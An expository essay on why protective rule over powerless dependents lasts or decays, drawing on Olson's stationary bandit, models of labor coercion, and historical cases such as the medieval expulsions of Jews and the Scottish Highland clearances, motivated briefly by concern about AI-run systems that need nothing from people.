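# When protective rule over dependents lasts and when it decays

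## What protective rule is and six things that might sustain it

In protective rule, a stronger party claims a duty to look after a group that cannot remove it from power. Kings have claimed this duty toward religious minorities, landlords toward their tenants, and empires toward the peoples they conquered. A government department or a hospital superintendent can also be a ruler in this sense. The dependents are the people whose safety or livelihood rests on the ruler's conduct. They may be rich or poor, and they may petition, strike or riot, but they cannot replace the ruler.

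Some arrangements of this kind lasted for centuries. Others ended in eviction, expulsion or massacre, sometimes under the same dynasty that had promised protection. The question of what made the difference has come up again because AI-run systems might rule over people without needing anything from them. These are economies, states or organizations in which AI does most of the work and makes most of the decisions.

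Decay means a lasting fall in the protection a ruler actually gives, whether through neglect, dispossession, expulsion or killing. We can judge whether it has happened by whether the dependents kept their land, had enough to eat, and saw neighbors who robbed them held to account. What rulers professed is weak evidence, because almost all of them professed the same thing. The economist Mancur Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, pointed out that the winners write the history, so accounts of how a dynasty began tend to dwell on "lofty motives", and that autocrats of all kinds usually claim their subjects want them. By this test, a charter that nobody enforces gives no protection, while a king who despises a minority but still punishes its attackers is protecting it. Because decay must be lasting, a riot or a hungry winter doesn't count if the ruler afterward restores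 what the dependents lost.

Six things might sustain protection once a ruler has promised it: the dependents' usefulness, competition among rulers, external oversight, legal standing, an exit option and a binding ideology. Economists have worked out the theory of usefulness in the most detail, and much of the analysis of the other five starts from the gaps in that theory.

### Usefulness and the stationary bandit

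Usefulness is what the ruler gains from the dependents in labor, taxes, soldiers or services. Olson built a theory of government on it. He got the idea from a book about Feng Yu-hsiang, one of the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. The warlords taxed their territories heavily and pocketed much of the money. But Feng also used his army to suppress bandits, and he defeated the sizable force of a raider known as White Wolf. Most people in his domain apparently much preferred him to the raiders. Olson asked why people would prefer a thief who stayed to one who left.

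Olson argues that a thief who stays, a "stationary bandit", benefits from what his victims will produce next year. He takes only part of their income, so that they have a reason to keep producing. He stops others from robbing or killing them, because each of them is a source of revenue. He will also pay for public order and other improvements if these raise taxable income enough. A "roving bandit" has none of these reasons. Olson compares the stationary bandit to a rancher, who guards and waters his cattle for what they yield.

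McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, turned the idea into a formal model, and Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, later restated it in a few equations. Call the country's output Y, the share of it that the ruler takes in tax t, and the ruler's spending on public goods G. Public goods here are things such as courts, roads and defense that make people more productive. The ruler's surplus is tY − G. One more dollar of G costs the ruler a dollar and brings in t × dY/dG, where dY/dG is the extra output that the dollar produces. It therefore pays to keep spending until

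t × dY/dG = 1

and to stop there. A ruler who takes a third of output stops when the last dollar spent raises output by three dollars. If taxes did no damage to incentives, the country as a whole would gain from going on until the last dollar raised output by only one. So the ruler spends too little, though as Olson stresses, the gain from replacing violent anarchy with even minimal order is often enormous.

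The model has a single G for the whole realm. Suppose instead that the ruler can direct spending at particular groups, and let G₁ be the amount spent on one of them. By the same reasoning, the ruler spends on that group until t × dY/dG₁ = 1. If the group adds nothing to output, however well the ruler protects it, then dY/dG₁ is zero at every level of spending, and the best amount to spend is zero. A group that does add to output can also get nothing. If t is one third and the first dollar of protection raises output by two dollars, the ruler collects about 67 cents on it and loses money. If later dollars do no better than the first, the ruler spends nothing on this group either, although protecting it would make the country richer.

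Some protection reaches such people anyway, because the ruler cannot easily withhold it. A road that soldiers patrol is safe for everyone who travels on it. McGuire and Olson prove a stronger result for rule by a large group. If the group earns a big enough share of the country's income, it does best by taking nothing from the rest, and it ends up treating the powerless remainder as well as it treats itself. But this result depends on everyone paying the same tax rate and sharing the same public goods, so it offers little assurance to a group that the rulers can single out. The model also counts public goods only as inputs to production, so it leaves out food for people too old to work.

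McGuire (2015) acknowledges other simplifications in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*. The 1996 model held the supply of labor fixed, and in the later version the king keeps power indefinitely, spends nothing to do so, and faces no revolts. The king also cannot replace one workforce with another, which leaves out replaceability, meaning how easily the ruler can get the same gain from someone or something else. Even dependents who yield a great deal are in danger if the ruler can easily find a substitute.

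Protection also depends on how long the ruler expects to stay in power. If a merchant's stock is worth 100 and yields 15 a year in taxes, a king who expects to reign for ten more years would collect 150 by leaving it alone, while one who expects only five would collect 75 and gains more by seizing it. Olson's general rule is that rulers gain by confiscating any asset whose tax yield over their remaining tenure is less than its value, so a ruler with no future in power behaves like a roving bandit. He thinks this is why subjects could sincerely wish the king a long life.

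*Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, raises the more basic objection that real stationary bandits such as Stalin and Mao probably didn't resemble profit-maximizers. Olson partly allowed for this, since he thought most of the harm autocrats did to society came from their appetite for military power, prestige and larger domains. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, because an autocrat who wants a bigger army still needs taxpayers to fund it, whereas one who sees a class of subjects as enemies may destroy them even if that reduces tax revenue.

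### Why scarce labor can bring better treatment or tighter coercion

Workers sometimes do well when there are few of them, as we would expect if usefulness protects people. At other times, their masters have responded to the shortage by forbidding them to leave.

The economist Evsey Domar explained the second outcome in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969). Where good land is free, peasants will not work for a landlord for less than they could earn on their own farms. The landlord must pay them that much, which leaves nothing for rent. Free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work therefore cannot all exist together, though any two can. A government that wants a landowning class in an empty country has to take away the peasants' freedom to move.

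Domar's main example is Russia. From the middle of the fifteenth century Moscow needed a large army and could not pay for it out of taxes, so it gave its soldiers land to live off. The land was worth little without people to work it, and peasants were leaving for newly conquered territory in the east and southeast. Landowners competed hard for those who remained. The great magnates could offer peasants privileges and protection, so they did best and favored free movement. The lesser servicemen, who kept losing workers to them, wanted it stopped. The magnates' power declined, the servicemen got their way, and the peasants, who had been free before 1550, were serfs a hundred years later.

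Serfdom did not return in England, even though the Black Death of 1348 made labor very scarce there too. Domar admits that the hypothesis is of little value for this case and turns to politics, suggesting that landlords who had lost many peasants welcomed free movement and those who had lost few opposed it. But Klein and Ogilvie, two economic historians who later tested the idea on Bohemia, found that economic fundamentals did help shape serfdom, though politics and other factors could also affect it.

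*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) fits both outcomes into one model. An employer decides how much to spend on "guns", meaning guards, confiscated identity papers, friendly courts and anything else that makes refusing the job worse for the worker. A worker who refuses gets an outside option, such as a wage in town, minus the harm the guns can do. More guns therefore let the employer offer worse terms. The employer pays when the work succeeds, and coercion lowers each payment. Because hard workers succeed more often, guns are worth most to an employer who wants hard work. Getting hard work from a worker with a better outside option costs more, so the employer settles for less effort and spends less on force.

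A shortage of labor has two opposing effects on coercion. Fewer workers produce less, so the price of their output rises and their effort becomes more valuable, which encourages coercion. But wages elsewhere also rise, which improves workers' outside option and discourages it. Coercion therefore increases only if the shortage raises the price of output by more than it raises the outside option. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this explains why western and eastern Europe diverged. After the plague, workers in the west could flee to towns. When population fell in the east, towns were few and weak and western buyers wanted the region's crops, so landlords coerced workers more. They do not test this interpretation statistically, but it accounts for a contrast that labor scarcity alone cannot explain.

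In the same model, coerced workers are worse off under a more productive employer, because their effort is worth more and the employer uses more force to get it. They may earn about as much as free workers while living much worse, so wage records alone cannot show whether protection has decayed. A ruler has a reason to keep useful people, but has to share the proceeds with them only if they have an outside option.

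The greater productivity of free labor doesn't necessarily lead owners to free their slaves, either. In Domar's calculation, an owner frees slaves only if the extra output of free workers exceeds their extra cost. Suppose a free worker produces 100 and is paid 50, while a slave produces 70 and costs 15 to keep. Freeing the slave would add 30 to output but 35 to the owner's costs, so the owner refuses. Domar thought slavery was most certain to end in a crowded country, where wages fall to subsistence and a free worker costs hardly more than a slave. Owning people then becomes pointless, so they go free for as long as they stay poor. At that point, the landlord has little reason to hold on to any particular worker or keep that worker alive.

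### Rivals, exits, overseers and courts

Rulers compete either to attract and keep subjects or to take income from the same subjects. Competition to attract subjects led magnates to offer Russian peasants privileges and protection. It can fail when rulers agree to stop bidding or get a government to stop it. Competition for the same people's income harms subjects from the start. Azfar and McGuire note that people are worse off under several competing warlords than under one dictator, because a warlord who shares victims with others gains less from leaving the victims anything.

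An exit option is a real chance for dependents to leave for somewhere that will take them in. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) treats leaving and protest as basic elements of most political situations. The threat of leaving can make a ruler behave if the ruler would lose something by it, but a ruler who wants the land empty will welcome the departure. Exit can also hurt those who stay. Domar notes that Russian peasant communities, which owed their taxes collectively, objected to members leaving because the rest had to pay the missing share until the next census.

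External oversight is review of the ruler's conduct by a body the ruler does not control. It might work because a ruler can lose money, reputation or office once an outsider documents abuses that would have had no consequences in private. It fails when the overseer can only watch, or can only help in minor ways. Azfar and McGuire illustrate the second problem by imagining an autocrat who allows a perfectly benevolent local government to levy its own taxes and provide its own services. The local government chooses to do nothing, because the autocrat already taxes so heavily that any extra service would be worth less to the people than the extra tax would cost them. A lower tax from the autocrat would help them, but the local government has no power over that.

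Legal standing is the dependents' right to bring a claim against those who harm them and have it decided. Unlike inspection, it lets the injured party start the process without waiting for an official to notice the harm. Its weakness is that judges may be unable to restrain the ruler. Olson argues that no court can hold an autocrat to a promise, because a ruler whom a court could overrule would not be an autocrat. He finds no historical example of a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who respected their subjects' property and contracts. Dependents may still be able to bring claims against other people, because a king may be happy for judges to restrain a landlord or tax collector whose thefts reduce the king's revenue.

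Both oversight and legal standing need an enforcer, someone with the power to make a ruler obey a law, charter or overseer. An enforcer is harder to find than a law or an inspector, because anyone strong enough to coerce the ruler is also strong enough to rob the dependents, and may have no more reason than the ruler to look after them.

Binding ideology, a belief that makes the ruler protect dependents even when doing so is against the ruler's interests, is the only one of the six that could work on a ruler who gains nothing from the dependents and fears nobody. The belief might be religious, or a matter of honor or professional duty. It can fail because the next ruler does not share it, and it can also come to justify harming the people it once protected. It is also hard to identify, because sincere and cynical rulers act alike when protection benefits them. The evidence has to come from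 times when protection went against the ruler's interests and the ruler continued it anyway.

### A bookkeeping condition

It helps to have one way of adding these things up. The condition below is this reference's own device and comes from none of the works above. Protection continues while

V + S + B > K + A

with every quantity in the same units and over the period the ruler cares about:

- V is what the dependents yield to the ruler.
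- S is the penalty the ruler expects for abandoning them.
- B is what the ruler will pay out of belief.
- K is the cost of caring for them.
- A is what the same land or money would earn in another use.

If V = 100, K = 40 and A = 50, with S and B both zero, the left side is 100 and the right side is 90, so a purely selfish ruler whom nobody supervises keeps protecting the dependents. If V falls to 60, the right side is still 90, so S and B together must supply more than 30. Suppose the law sets a fine of 200 for abandoning the dependents, but an enforcer collects it only one time in ten. The fine then counts as 20, and the ruler's beliefs must be worth more than 10. If the enforcer collects it one time in five, the fine counts as 40 and is enough without any belief.

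Dependents can also lose protection because they become easier to replace, even if they remain as productive as before. If V stays at 100 but A rises from 50 to 70, perhaps because other tenants would pay more for the land, the right side rises to 110. Protection then requires more than 10 from S and B.

The condition concerns whether the ruler keeps protecting people, and we can infer little from it about how well they live. With V = 100 and A = 50, a selfish ruler could spend anything up to 50 on care and still come out ahead. Exit options and rival rulers mostly affect how much of that 50 the dependents get. But a group that has bargained K up to 49 has almost no margin left, so a small fall in V is enough to make it a burden. For most of history, nobody can measure the five quantities, but it is often possible to find out which of them changed before protection collapsed.

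### The seven cases

The seven cases differ in which of the six supports were present and in how they ended. Some ended by decree, some eroded slowly, and one has not ended so far. If every group of dependents had had all six supports, nobody could tell which of them mattered. Comparing the cases can show where a support held or failed, though seven hand-picked cases cannot show how often protective rule decays in general.

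Jews under royal, imperial and papal protection in medieval Europe paid heavily for it and had several protectors, who were often rivals. Highland tenants in Scotland depended on clan chiefs who had once needed them as fighting men. In New Spain, the colony centered on Mexico, Indigenous communities had a special court for their complaints. Peasants in neighboring Prussia and Mecklenburg lived under very different governments. Rulers in the League of Nations mandates and India's princely states faced outside review. Patients in asylums and state hospitals had inspectors and professional ideals to protect them but could seldom leave. The Gulf oil monarchies are rentier states, which get their income mainly from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their people's work, and they rule citizens and migrant workers on very different terms.

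## Jews under royal, imperial and papal protection in medieval Europe

By the thirteenth century, Jews in much of western Europe lived where they did by permission of a ruler who counted them as royal property. The relationship had often begun with an invitation. In 1084 the bishop of Speyer, on the Rhine, brought Jews to his town because he thought they would add greatly to its glory. According to *From the Persecuting to the Protective State?* (Anderson, Johnson and Koyama, 2013), other rulers also encouraged Jews to settle in the hope of more trade. In return for protecting the settlers from violence, the ruler could tax them at will.

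Lawyers later described this bargain as ownership. *The political economy of expulsion* (Koyama, 2010) cites a view attributed to the English jurist Henry of Bracton that a Jew could own nothing because whatever he acquired belonged to the king. An English statute of 1275, which appears in The National Archives' *Jews in England in 1290*, required every Jew over twelve to pay a yearly tax of three pence to the king, whose serf the Jew was. In the Holy Roman Empire, Jews were "chamber serfs", meaning serfs of the emperor's treasury. The emperor formally held all rights over them, including the right to decide which towns could admit them. But emperors mortgaged and granted these rights to princes, bishops and cities (Doten-Snitker, 2020, *Medieval Political Competition and the Attack on Ethnoreligious Diversity*), so a Jewish family could get a new protector because the old one needed cash.

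A ruler's protection gave Jews some safety from everyone except that ruler. Koyama points out that a medieval king had to keep most of his promises to barons, who had castles and soldiers. Jews had neither, so the king was an unconstrained despot toward them.

Rulers valued Jews mostly for the taxes on their lending. The Church condemned lending at interest, but in most of Europe its law bound only Christians. By 1200, Christian financiers in England had largely left lending against written bonds to Jews. The richest lender, Aaron of Lincoln, left about £100,000 when he died in 1186. Kings could tax Jews through tallage, which a lord could levy on his dependents whenever he chose, without anyone's consent. They had few other ways to raise a large sum quickly.

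Doten-Snitker objects to histories that center on moneylending. Many Jews in German lands farmed or lived in villages, and many Christians, including the Church, lent money for a price. Doten-Snitker argues that scholars who take medieval complaints about usury at face value end up blaming Jews for their own expulsion. The objection is weaker for England, where Jews depended on lending more than anywhere else in northern Europe. But even there most Jews were poor, and three people paid half of one tallage, so the whole community's protection rested on the usefulness of a few families.

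### England, from the royal registry to the expulsion of 1290

In March 1190, attackers led by indebted landowners massacred the Jews of York, apparently to burn the records of what they owed. According to a chronicler, Richard I was furious at both the insult to his authority and the loss to his treasury. In 1194 his government required Jews to register every loan. Officials kept a copy of each bond in a locked chest, and two Christians and two Jews held the keys. The system was run by the Exchequer of the Jewry, which was also a court and whose officers could seize the property of debtors who didn't pay. This gave Jews legal standing against their debtors but not against the king, who could now look in the chests to see how much each lender was worth.

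Barzel (1992), in *Confiscation by the Ruler*, explains why a king with this power might still leave the lenders their capital. Suppose they have 1,000 out on loan and the king taxes them 200 a year. If he seized the 1,000 and earned 10 percent on it himself, he would get only 100 a year, so he does better by continuing to tax them. Seizure becomes more profitable if he can earn 30 percent on the money. It can also become more profitable if untaxed competitors appear, because Jewish lenders then have to charge less and cannot pay as much tax.

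For a while the kings behaved roughly as Barzel's theory predicts, though John demanded £44,000 in a single tallage in 1211. In the 1230s a typical tallage was £3,000, and the community had several years to pay. Then Henry III, who was fighting expensive foreign wars and could get no new taxes from Parliament, demanded £13,333 in 1241 and £40,000 in 1244, before the Jews had finished paying the first sum. Stacey (1997), in *Parliamentary Negotiation and the Expulsion of the Jews from England*, estimates that the 4,000 to 5,000 Jews in England held bonds and goods worth about £133,000 in 1240, and that the crown had taken around half of this by 1258.

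England's Jews were not free to leave. In 1254 Elias of London, a leader of the community, asked Henry to let them go, offering in one chronicler's account to leave their houses and goods behind. Henry refused. When Elias fled with his own bonds, the king prosecuted him for carrying off royal property. Koyama argues that a right to leave would have limited what the king could take, since other rulers still wanted Jewish settlers.

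The heavy taxes also made enemies for the Jews. To raise cash, lenders called in loans early and sold bonds at a discount, often to courtiers, who were much more ruthless about seizing the land that secured a debt. Lesser landowners who had borrowed from a Jewish neighbor lost their estates to these courtiers. During the civil war of the 1260s, rebels massacred Jews in London, Worcester, Canterbury and elsewhere and destroyed the chests of bonds. From 1268 the knights who represented the counties in Parliament repeatedly refused to grant taxes unless the king restrained Jewish lending.

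In 1275 Edward I banned Jews from lending at interest. Koyama sees the ban as a concession made in return for a new duty on exported wool, while Stacey links it to a separate tax that Parliament voted in November. Either way, the king was replacing a shrinking source of income with a larger one. Jews were supposed to take up trade instead. Stacey thinks only a few managed to, but the historian Robin Mundill concluded that they were becoming merchants, according to *England's Jewish Solution*, a review of his book in Reviews in History.

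By 1290 Edward owed £110,000 to Italian bankers. In June he was still preparing another tallage on the Jews and had ordered the usual sealing of the chests, so Stacey infers that he was not yet planning to expel them. In July the knights in Parliament agreed to a tax of one fifteenth of the value of people's movable property, and on July 18 Edward ordered the Jews to leave by the start of November. Fewer than 2,000 remained to be expelled. The tax came to £116,346, the largest single grant any medieval English king received, while the planned tallage would have raised a few thousand pounds.

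A second ban on lending would have been less drastic than expulsion, but the knights had no reason to believe Edward would uphold it. He had a reputation for breaking promises, and in 1285 he had considered legalizing Jewish lending again. While Jews remained in England, he or a later king could allow them to lend again and tax the business. Expulsion made that hard to do. Parliament was the first body in England that could reliably make the king give concessions in return for taxes, and it represented the Jews' debtors. A check on the ruler can therefore leave dependents worse off if they are not represented in it.

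Barzel and Koyama disagree about how far confiscation explains the end of royal protection in England. Barzel thinks the king could ruin Jewish lenders because Italian ones were replacing them, but concedes that the evidence is spotty and cannot explain why the king left the Italians alone. Koyama replies that the Italians lent to a tiny elite and that Edward gained little directly from the expulsion. Edward took over about £20,000 of debts and never collected most of them. The two accounts conflict less than this suggests, because Barzel dates the confiscation to Henry III's taxes after 1239 and attributes the expulsion to popular hostility. Barzel's theory fits the destruction of Jewish wealth fairly well, but Koyama's account of a bargain with Parliament is a better fit for the expulsion in 1290.

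Religious hatred may have mattered more than Koyama allows. Koyama argues that a king who simply wanted Jews gone would have been glad to see them leave, whereas the crown kept them from leaving. But Henry did that in the 1240s and 1250s, when they were still rich, so this is weak evidence of what Edward wanted in 1290. Edward had expelled Jews from Gascony, his territory in southwestern France, in 1287, before the English Parliament had offered him anything for expelling Jews.

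Philip IV of France expelled Jews for their property. Johnson and Koyama (2019), in *Jewish Communities, Conditional Toleration, and Rent-Seeking*, describe how soldiers and bailiffs surrounded every Jewish home in France on the morning of July 22, 1306. Surprising everyone at once left them less time to hide valuables or bribe officials. Philip gave up all the taxes they would have paid in the future, but a later calculation cited by Anderson and colleagues suggests that this may have been rational at the going interest rate of 12 percent. At that rate, an income of 100 a year forever is worth about 833 up front, so a king who was short of money could do better by seizing property worth more than that.

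### What harvests and the plague did to protection

England and France are only two cases, and historians can find a special reason for each. Anderson and colleagues looked for a general pattern in 933 European cities with Jewish populations between 1100 and 1800. They compared the dates of 785 expulsions by rulers and towns with estimates of April-to-September temperatures, since a cold growing season usually meant a poor harvest. In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, a fall of about a third of a degree Celsius raised the chance of an expulsion within five years by one to two percentage points, from a base of around 2.5 percent. The effect was larger where the soil was poor.

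Cold weather contributed to expulsions of Jews indirectly, through bad harvests. A bad harvest cut tax revenue, which tempted rulers to seize property, and it also caused unrest that weak rulers tried to calm by sacrificing an unpopular minority. Temperature is useful evidence because neither rulers nor Jews could influence it. But it is hard to tell from the study whether rulers acted out of greed or fear of riots, since a cold summer would produce both.

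After 1600 the link between cold weather and expulsion disappeared. Anderson and colleagues attribute much of this change to stronger states, which could tax everyone and withstand a riot. If that is right, Jews became safer as rulers came to need their money less. That does not fit well with a theory that usefulness alone explains protection, though it makes sense if desperate rulers are more dangerous than indifferent ones. In a summary on VoxEU, an economic research site, the researchers say that weaker religious feeling and the growth of markets could also explain the change. Another possible explanation is that many of the most dangerous cities had already expelled their Jews by 1600.

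The Black Death of 1347 to 1352 was a much larger shock. It killed around 40 percent of Europe's people, and Christians in many towns accused Jews of causing it by poisoning wells. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2019), in *Negative shocks and mass persecutions*, studied the 124 towns that had a Jewish community in 1347 and for which they could estimate the death rate. Townspeople or their rulers persecuted Jews in about half of these towns. They found that persecution was less likely in towns with higher death rates.

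The researchers' explanation is that more deaths gave people more reason to look for someone to blame, but also made the surviving lenders and traders harder to replace. They could not observe either motive, so they looked at where the pattern was stronger or weaker. High mortality protected Jews more in towns where they lent money or served trade, much as Saumitra Jha found for Muslim traders in Indian ports. It protected them less near the places where the poisoning rumors began, and less where the plague arrived at Christmas or Easter, when Christians traditionally blamed Jews for the death of Jesus. These comparisons support the explanation, though 124 towns is a small sample to divide so many ways. Economic usefulness reduced the danger but did not remove it, and some towns killed Jews despite strong economic reasons to keep them.

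If being hard to replace protects a minority, new competitors should put it at risk. Becker and Pascali (2019) tested this in *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict*, using the Reformation in Germany. As Jedwab and colleagues summarize the results, persecutions and antisemitic publications increased where Protestantism exposed Jewish lenders to competition from Christians. The increase was larger in cities where trade had been important.

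### Several rulers claiming the same taxes

In Germany, a Jewish community might owe money to the emperor, a bishop and a city council at the same time. Finley and Koyama (2018) argue in *Plague, Politics, and Pogroms* that competing claims like these made Jews less safe. They found that violence against Jews during the Black Death was worse under archbishops, bishops and imperial free cities, which contested the emperor's rights, than in places the emperor governed himself.

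The model in Finley and Koyama's 2016 working paper shows why. Lenders who do a volume of business x earn αx from it, where α measures how profitable lending is, and their costs are x²/2. If rulers together take a share τ of the earnings, the lenders do best by lending α(1 − τ). A single ruler maximizes revenue by taking half. Two rulers who set their taxes separately each take a third, so the combined tax is higher and lending shrinks. In general, each of n rulers collects

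α²/(n + 1)²

With α = 6, a ruler who taxes alone collects 9, and two rulers collect 4 each. The total falls only to 8, but each of the two has less than half as much to lose as the sole ruler. If guarding the community costs 5, the sole ruler will pay for it, but neither of the two will pay for it alone, even though together they could afford to.

To test this, Finley and Koyama scored what happened to 340 Jewish communities from 1 (spared) to 5 (destroyed). All but 37 suffered some harm. Communities under the contested kinds of ruler scored higher by roughly a sixth to a quarter of the scale. However, the emperor's record hardly suggests a reliable protector. Charles IV kept Jews safe in Bohemia, where he was also king, but he gave Frankfurt, Nuremberg and Worms his rights over their Jews, who were then massacred. He even arranged in advance who would get Jews' houses and goods if there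 was a riot.

Doten-Snitker reached a nearly opposite result by studying expulsions. The study covered 811 cities in the western part of the Empire between 1000 and 1520, and counted how many rulers held rights in each city instead of assigning it to one. Expulsion was less likely where more rulers shared power. Going from an average of 1.3 rulers to 2.3 cut the odds by about half, while the odds were nearly four times as high in cities where a ruler lived. But conflict between rulers made expulsion more likely. The odds were nearly three times as high in imperial cities, where local leaders and a distant emperor often disagreed about who was in charge, and they also rose where a treaty or conquest had changed who ruled.

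The two findings may be compatible, because rulers have to order an expulsion, while a massacre can happen because nobody sends soldiers to stop it. Several lords who must agree on an expulsion and split the proceeds may never order one. On this view, divided authority makes rulers worse at both harming and protecting people. Doten-Snitker's figures don't clearly support this reading, though, since cities with more rulers were no more likely to have a pogrom instead of an expulsion. The studies also measure division differently and cover different periods, so the effect of having several rulers remains unsettled.

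In other work, Johnson and Koyama argue that fragmented states were weak, and that weak states governed through special rules for particular groups because they couldn't enforce general ones. Doten-Snitker instead thinks that what mattered, whatever the strength of the government, was the contest among Christian elites, in which expelling Jews was a way to show who was in charge.

Cologne fits Doten-Snitker's account well. The city and its archbishop, Dietrich, shared rights over the Jews and had fought for nearly ten years over who was supreme. The Jews were worth a lot to the city, which had collected 18,800 marks from them in taxes in a decade, along with large forced loans. They also had some legal standing, and took the archbishop to court three times to dispute his right to fine them. In 1424 the city and Dietrich settled. The city expelled the Jews, and Dietrich compensated it and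 moved many of them to his own towns nearby, where he alone could tax them. When King Sigismund of Germany demanded that the city take them back, its councilors replied with a list of religious accusations they hadn't needed to make the deal.

Deals like this were exceptional. Doten-Snitker (2020) emphasizes in *Contexts of State Violence* that most cities never expelled their Jews. Of 2,048 observations, each covering one city for 20 to 100 years, only 116 include an expulsion, and more than a third of these came between 1451 and 1500. Any explanation of expulsions that relies on permanent features of medieval life, such as Christian hostility or the ban on usury, has to account for the long periods when rulers did not expel Jews.

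### The popes' promise of protection

The popes had a religious reason to protect Jews. Christian theologians, following Augustine, held that Jews should survive in a subordinate position as witnesses to the truth of scripture. Around 1120 Pope Calixtus II issued a bull, or formal papal decree, known as *Sicut Judaeis*. It forbade Christians to baptize Jews by force, to injure or rob them without a legal judgment, or to disturb their festivals and cemeteries. More than a dozen later popes reissued it, partly because Jews asked each new pope to confirm it and partly because Christians kept violating it.

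Outside their own territory, popes relied on rulers to enforce their protection, and those rulers often had other plans. During the Black Death, Clement VI issued two further bulls condemning the attacks and rejecting the story about poisoned wells, but most Jewish communities in the Empire still suffered violence. *Sicut Judaeis* also did not stop the kings of England and France from expelling Jews. The Church undermined its own promise by condemning the lending that made Jews valuable to rulers. *Banishing Usury* (Dorin 2015) shows that from 1274, canon law supported the expulsion of foreign moneylenders, most of them Christians from northern Italy. Over the same period, rulers came under pressure to purify their communities, and Doten-Snitker argues that this made expulsion look like a Christian duty.

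Rome is a better test, since there the pope could enforce his own rule. No pope ever expelled the Jews from the city, and they stayed even after 1682, when Innocent XI closed their loan banks and so removed much of their economic value. The doctrine of protection seems to have bound the popes, though Rome's Jews also still paid taxes and the popes hoped to convert them. But the doctrine did not prevent serious harm. In 1555 Paul IV forced the Jews of Rome into a walled ghetto, made them sell their real estate and barred them from most trades. In 1569 Pius V expelled Jews from the rest of the papal territory in Italy except Ancona, a port that needed Jewish merchants for its eastern trade. The doctrine helped preserve a Jewish community in Rome but did not protect it from poverty, and popes who professed it did not feel bound to apply it in their other towns.

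### Refuge in Poland-Lithuania and the Ottoman Empire

Jews expelled by western rulers often found other rulers willing to take them. Polish rulers had granted Jews charters of protection since 1264, and according to Finley and Koyama, King Casimir III was one of the few rulers who kept them safe during the Black Death. When Ferdinand and Isabella expelled the Jews of Spain in 1492, the Ottoman sultan Bayezid II admitted many of them, and they built a large textile industry in Salonica. Ottoman law gave Jews a recognized, though inferior, status in return for a special tax.

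These refuges saved a great many people but did little to restrain the rulers who drove them out. A ruler who wanted Jews to stay could forbid them to leave, as Henry III had. Ferdinand and Isabella expelled Jews who would not convert and forbade them to take gold, silver or coins. Jews could therefore leave mainly after protection had already failed, and they lost much of what they owned when they did.

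The new arrangements also depended on what hosts wanted. Grand Duke Alexander expelled the Jews of Lithuania in 1495 and let them return in 1503. In Poland, many Jews came to manage estates and collect rents for noble landlords, who protected them because they did this work well. The peasants who paid the rents saw them as the landlords' agents. When Cossacks and peasants rose against Polish rule in Ukraine in 1648, they killed thousands of Jews, and the nobles who had employed Jews could not stop the killing.

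## Highland tenants and their clan chiefs, 1746 to 1886

Between about 1760 and 1860, Highland landlords, many of them the heirs of clan chiefs, evicted the people of entire districts in what became known as the Highland Clearances. Nobody has a reliable count, but Historic Environment Scotland, the public body that looks after the country's historic sites, cites estimates ranging from 70,000 to more than 150,000 people displaced. Medieval kings protected Jews as useful outsiders, whereas a clan chief ruled people who spoke the same language, often had the same surname and regarded the chief as the head of their family. If a sense of duty could make rulers go on protecting people who were no longer profitable, it would likely have done so in the Highlands.

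### Land in return for service

A chief let much of the clan's land to kinsmen called tacksmen, who sublet it to small tenants and led them into battle as officers in wartime. *Aspects of commerce, community and culture* (McGeachy, 1988) quotes an early description of a farm that paid £30 a year in rent and supported about 71 people. The farm work needed far fewer people, but historically a chief used clan land to maintain a fighting force. The Earl of Selkirk, a landowner who favored emigration, wrote in *On Emigration and the State of the Highlands* (1805) that in the old Highlands almost every spot held as many families as its produce could feed.

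Tenants believed this service gave them a claim to the land. The Gaelic word for this claim, dùthchas, can also mean a person's native place or inherited character. In *Dùthchas*, Dziadowiec (2025) traced the word through Gaelic poetry from 1640 to 1900. In the first half of that period, poets mostly used it when praising chiefs, to set out what the people expected of them. A chief who ignored these expectations lost legitimacy. By the nineteenth century, after many chiefs had ignored them, poets described dùthchas as a right that tenants held whatever the chief did.

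Scots law never recognized dùthchas, the customary claim to stay on the land, so no court would make a landlord honor it. Chiefs usually held their land by charter from the Crown, and most tenants had nothing in writing. Historians often say that a family acquired dùthchas after three generations on the same land, but Dziadowiec followed the citations back and found little evidence for the rule. The custom did sometimes help tacksmen in the eighteenth century. One estate let William Mackintosh keep a farm despite large arrears because he was so attached to it as his dùthchas. In 1750, however, the commissioners of the Gordon estate wanted to be rid of people who claimed a right to stay without a lease.

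The case of Argyll suggests how much military service was worth to tenants. In 1737 the second Duke of Argyll, deep in debt, began to let land on the islands of Mull and Tiree and in the mainland district of Morvern to the highest bidder. Loyalty and military service had previously decided who got it, according to Cameron's *The Highland Clearances* (2015). McGeachy reports that rents on Mull and Tiree rose by 60 percent just as harvests failed and cattle prices fell. Between 1738 and 1743 tenants paid an average of £980 a year out of £1,320 due. One of the duke's agents threatened to resign rather than be "the executioner of the people".

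The third duke inherited in 1743, when a Jacobite rising to restore the exiled Stuart kings was becoming more likely. He lowered some rents, replaced open bidding with private offers and required oaths of allegiance. McGeachy sees the last two measures partly as an attempt to rebuild the clan's military strength. The tenants got better terms when the duke again expected to need them as soldiers.

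### Recruits and kelp workers

After defeating the Jacobite rising of 1745 at Culloden in April 1746, the government set out to break the chiefs' military power. Parliament abolished their hereditary courts and, from March 1748, ended ward holding, a tenure based on military service. *Scottish Land Reform* (Random Scottish History, 2022) reprints the measure from a magazine of the time. Chiefs could no longer use their tenants to fight neighbors or the king.

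The historian Devine (1987) warns against making too much of this point as the start of the clearances. The state had been extending its control over the Highlands since the early seventeenth century, and major changes in farming did not begin until twenty years or more after Culloden. Devine thinks the growth of markets for Highland goods in the late eighteenth century mattered more. The delay suggests that tenants could lose much of their military value and still keep their land, as long as nobody else would pay much more for it.

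Landlords also raised whole regiments from their estates for the British Army, which recruited nearly 75,000 Highlanders between 1756 and 1815. They promised land to men who enlisted, and then created small individual holdings, or crofts, to keep the promise. As late as the 1800s, tenants on several estates believed that their families had earned secure possession by serving in recent wars, rather than in clan battles, but this belief had no more legal force than dùthchas.

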